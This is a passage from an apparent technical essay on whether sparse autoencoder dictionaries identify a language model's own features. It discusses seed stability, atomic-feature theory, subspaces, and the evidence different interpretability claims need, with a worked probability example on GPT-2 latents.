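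Peng's group compares this to designing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would need to combine that word with another meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient in the end. This depends on the two things also occurring apart, so the theorem assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths.

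Real concepts often break this assumption. "Labrador" never occurs without "dog", so no input combines "labrador" with $K-1$ atoms that exclude "dog". For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues guarantee only that a good dictionary identifies which inputs activate each common feature. The direction of a child feature such as "labrador" can still differ between dictionaries.

The condition on $A$ also excludes planes like the one for the hour of the day. Three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so for $K \ge 2$ some nonzero $v$ gives $Av = 0$. Peng and colleagues reply that curved structure doesn't require such directions, because correlated activations can produce it by themselves. For example, take three perpendicular atoms with activations

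$$1+\cos\theta, \qquad 1+\cos(\theta-120^\circ), \qquad 1+\cos(\theta-240^\circ)$$

As $\theta$ runs through the hours, the sum of the three atoms traces a circle. The atoms satisfy the condition on $A$, but the circle doesn't determine them, because rotating all three about its axis gives another perpendicular set with activations of the same form. Singling out one set requires each atom to also occur without the others, and whether the parts of a circular concept ever do is an empirical question about the model.

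Peng and colleagues also tested whether SAEs trained on different data share latents. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across each pair of SAEs at a cosine of 0.7. Principal components, the perpendicular axes along which data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%, so the overlap between SAEs is unlikely to come only from similarity between the collections. The overlap is evidence for shared atoms only if the SAEs started from different random weights, because shared starting weights can also produce matches.

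No particular share of matches would contradict the theorem, because it guarantees recovery only of atoms that are common enough relative to an unspecified constant. But it does predict that the most common atoms recur most reliably. In the embedding models, more prevalent latents were more likely to persist in wider dictionaries. In language models, latents that recur also fire more often on average, though in Lim's tests frequency did not predict well which individual latents would recur. Peng's group has not yet tested the theory on residual streams, where most of the disagreement between seeds appears.

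Even if the theory held for every layer, a list of atoms would describe what each layer stores but not how the next layer computes with it. To show that no mechanism for deception exists, an investigator would still have to account for those computations, including any tacit knowledge in them.

### A useful division or a stable one

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. They compare finding features to dividing the space into categories, which people can divide further. On this view, there is no single correct dictionary.

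They attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima, which supports this view less than it seems to. A single best dictionary could still exist among those optima, and a better search might find it.

Leask and colleagues are more cautious. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist and acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend looking for such units with other methods, or trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

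This is good advice when the task has its own measure of success. Someone who uses a latent to detect spam can count the errors, and it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same latent. The advice is less helpful when the result is a claim about the model, because two dictionaries could both be useful and still support different claims.

Song and colleagues accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but argue that researchers making claims about causes or safety must define how much stability is enough and then measure it. They respond to the objection that researchers should study circuits instead of individual latents by arguing that a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change between runs.

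The cosine between matched latents also appears to track how similar their explanations are. For two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the gap is large.

Song and colleagues demand more consistency across runs than some uses need. They list steering among the methods that rely on latents being well defined across runs, but adding a given vector to a given model's activations has the same effect whichever SAE supplied the vector. Stability matters when a researcher calls that vector the model's representation of a concept. Song and colleagues also warn that preferring consistent latents may lead researchers to overlook rare patterns, such as those for languages with little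 training text.

### Units larger than one direction

Units larger than a single latent, such as the plane for the hour of the day, could also reconcile the evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret part of the disagreement between seeds this way. Paulo and Belrose mention a related possibility, that SAEs with different seeds approximate the same nonlinear feature with different sets of directions.

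This view gives researchers something definite to compare, since they can test whether two planes are equal without matching any latents. But the boundaries between subspaces are hard to find. The unstable latents on GPT-2 span several hundred dimensions, far too many for a single concept, and nobody has divided that region into smaller subspaces that recur. Researchers also need to explain what the parts of a subspace do. If they know that a model stores the hour in a particular plane, they still don't know which rotation or threshold the next layer applies to it.

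No SAE dictionary tested so far is canonical, since each fails at least one of the three requirements. Some directions are reproducible and affect the model, and these are the best candidates for its own units. It is still unresolved whether the remainder consists of undiscovered directions, larger subspaces or something that no list would capture.

### What each claim about a latent needs

Most published uses of SAEs don't depend on settling that question, but they make claims of very different strength.

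"This latent fires on X" is a claim about the SAE. Testing it requires text that the explainer hasn't seen, including close relatives of X on which the latent should not fire, and a count of the cases of X that the latent misses. It doesn't require other seeds, because the claim is about one latent in one dictionary. The claim is weak evidence about what the model has learned, since latents of SAEs trained on a randomly initialised network also received good explanations.

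"Moving along this direction changes the output" is a claim about the model. It needs an intervention on the model's real activations and a comparison with random directions of the same length. It doesn't single out the direction, however. Suppose that a later layer responds to the component of the activation along a direction $u$. Adding $\alpha w$, where $w$ and $u$ have length one, changes that component by

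$$\alpha\,\cos(w, u)$$

A vector with a cosine of 0.5 to $u$ needs only twice the strength to have the same effect as $u$, so many different latents could steer the model towards the same concept.

The claim that the model represents X by this unit needs much more evidence. The latent should fire on nearly all cases of X, including any that a more specific latent might have absorbed. Its direction should recur in SAEs trained with other seeds and widths, and preferably in a different kind of SAE. Removing it should impair the model's handling of X more than removing its neighbours does, and no plane or larger subspace containing it should do better. Even then, as Smith points out, an Arabic feature only partly explains how a network recognises Arabic. A unit that detects Arabic letters and one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar could both be labelled "Arabic", and only the computation that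 feeds the unit distinguishes them.

"There is no latent for X, so the model lacks X" is the weakest of the six inferences. The dictionary may be too narrow, X may be spread over several latents, or this seed may not have produced a latent for it. If a latent for X appears in 5% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of 20 runs is 36% ($0.95^{20}$), and it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training a simple classifier for X directly on the model's activations, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, is more efficient. If the classifier succeeds, information about X is present, though the model may not use it. If it fails, the model could still represent X nonlinearly or handle it tacitly, so tests of the model's behaviour are also needed.

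When someone says that a model has N features, N is usually the dictionary width chosen for the autoencoder, minus the dead latents. N would describe the model itself only if it stopped growing as the dictionary widened and stayed the same across seeds and sparsity settings. Smith questions the common argument that far more features remain to be found because models can recall facts for which no latent exists. That argument assumes that a model must store every fact it can recall as a direction. In the atomic theory, N is a definite quantity, $M$, but Peng and colleagues treat its value as unknown and probably very large.

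To test whether two models share a feature, researchers compare when the latents fire. They can't compare directions because the two activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Peng and colleagues matched the latents of their two embedding models, with 131,072 latents each, by the correlation of their activations. About 11,000 pairs, roughly 8% of each dictionary, correlated at 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 correlated at 0.5 or more. The shared latents include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch.

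A match of this kind shows that both models encode the same property of the text. To show that they use it in the same way, researchers would have to intervene on both models. The low share of matches is weak evidence that the models differ, because two SAEs trained on the same model also disagree. The comparison needs a baseline for each model that measures how often features match between SAEs trained with different seeds.

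### An explanation that rests on five latents

Suppose that an analyst explains why GPT-2 completes a sentence as it does by pointing to five latents. Each has a reappearance probability of 0.75, the average in Gerasimov's 96-seed experiment. If the latents reappear independently, the chance that a new dictionary contains close counterparts of all five is

$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24$$

At least four of the five reappear 63% of the time, so a typical new dictionary would reproduce most but not all of the explanation.

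The average leaves out what matters most to an analyst, because few latents have a probability near 0.75. The table compares three situations with the same average. In the middle row, the analyst drew the five latents at random.

| Assumption | All five in one new dictionary | All five in each of two new dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every latent reappears 75% of the time, independently | 24% | 6% |
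| Three-quarters of latents always reappear and the rest never do | 24% | 24% |
| The five always reappear or vanish together | 75% | 56% |

In the middle row, a single new dictionary is enough to identify the explanations that will always hold. In the top row, an explanation that holds in one new dictionary is only slightly more likely to hold in the next. GPT-2 lies between the two. With about 52% stable and 10% unstable latents, only about 4% of random sets of five would be entirely stable, and about 40% would include at least one unstable latent. Analysts usually choose latents that are active and have large effects, which favours stable ones, so their explanations probably hold more often than those built from random sets.

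The bottom row is possible if the five latents share a subspace that each dictionary divides differently. Independence is therefore an assumption to test, and it could be wrong in either direction.

An explanation that doesn't reappear in the new dictionary may still be true, because that dictionary may express the same content through other latents. Before treating the five latents as parts of the model, the analyst should check three things.

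Retraining with other seeds shows which of the five latents are reliable. Song and colleagues find that two or three runs give a stable estimate of a dictionary's average consistency, but a single latent needs more runs. With ten new runs, a latent that has a 0.95 probability of reappearing in each run reappears in at least nine of them 91% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.75 does so 24% of the time. The analyst should report the result for each latent, because an average would hide a single unreliable latent even if the whole explanation depends on it.

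Dictionaries of other widths show whether the explanation depends on the chosen level of detail. If one of the five latents splits into three in a wider dictionary, the analyst should check which of the three is active on the sentence and whether the explanation still makes sense with the more specific label. If two of the five merge in a narrower dictionary, the explanation shouldn't rely on the difference between them unless an intervention shows that their effects differ.

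The most direct check uses the SAE only as a source of vectors. The analyst subtracts the five contributions from GPT-2's real activations, one at a time and then together, and measures the change in the completion. For comparison, the analyst also removes random vectors of the same size and the latents' nearest neighbours. The analyst can then remove the subspace spanned by the five directions and compare the effect with that of removing the subspace spanned by the latents that serve the same function in another seed's dictionary. If removing either subspace has the same effect but the individual latents don't match, the explanation should refer to the subspace. If only one latent's removal changes the completion, the other four may describe the text without contributing to the model's answer.
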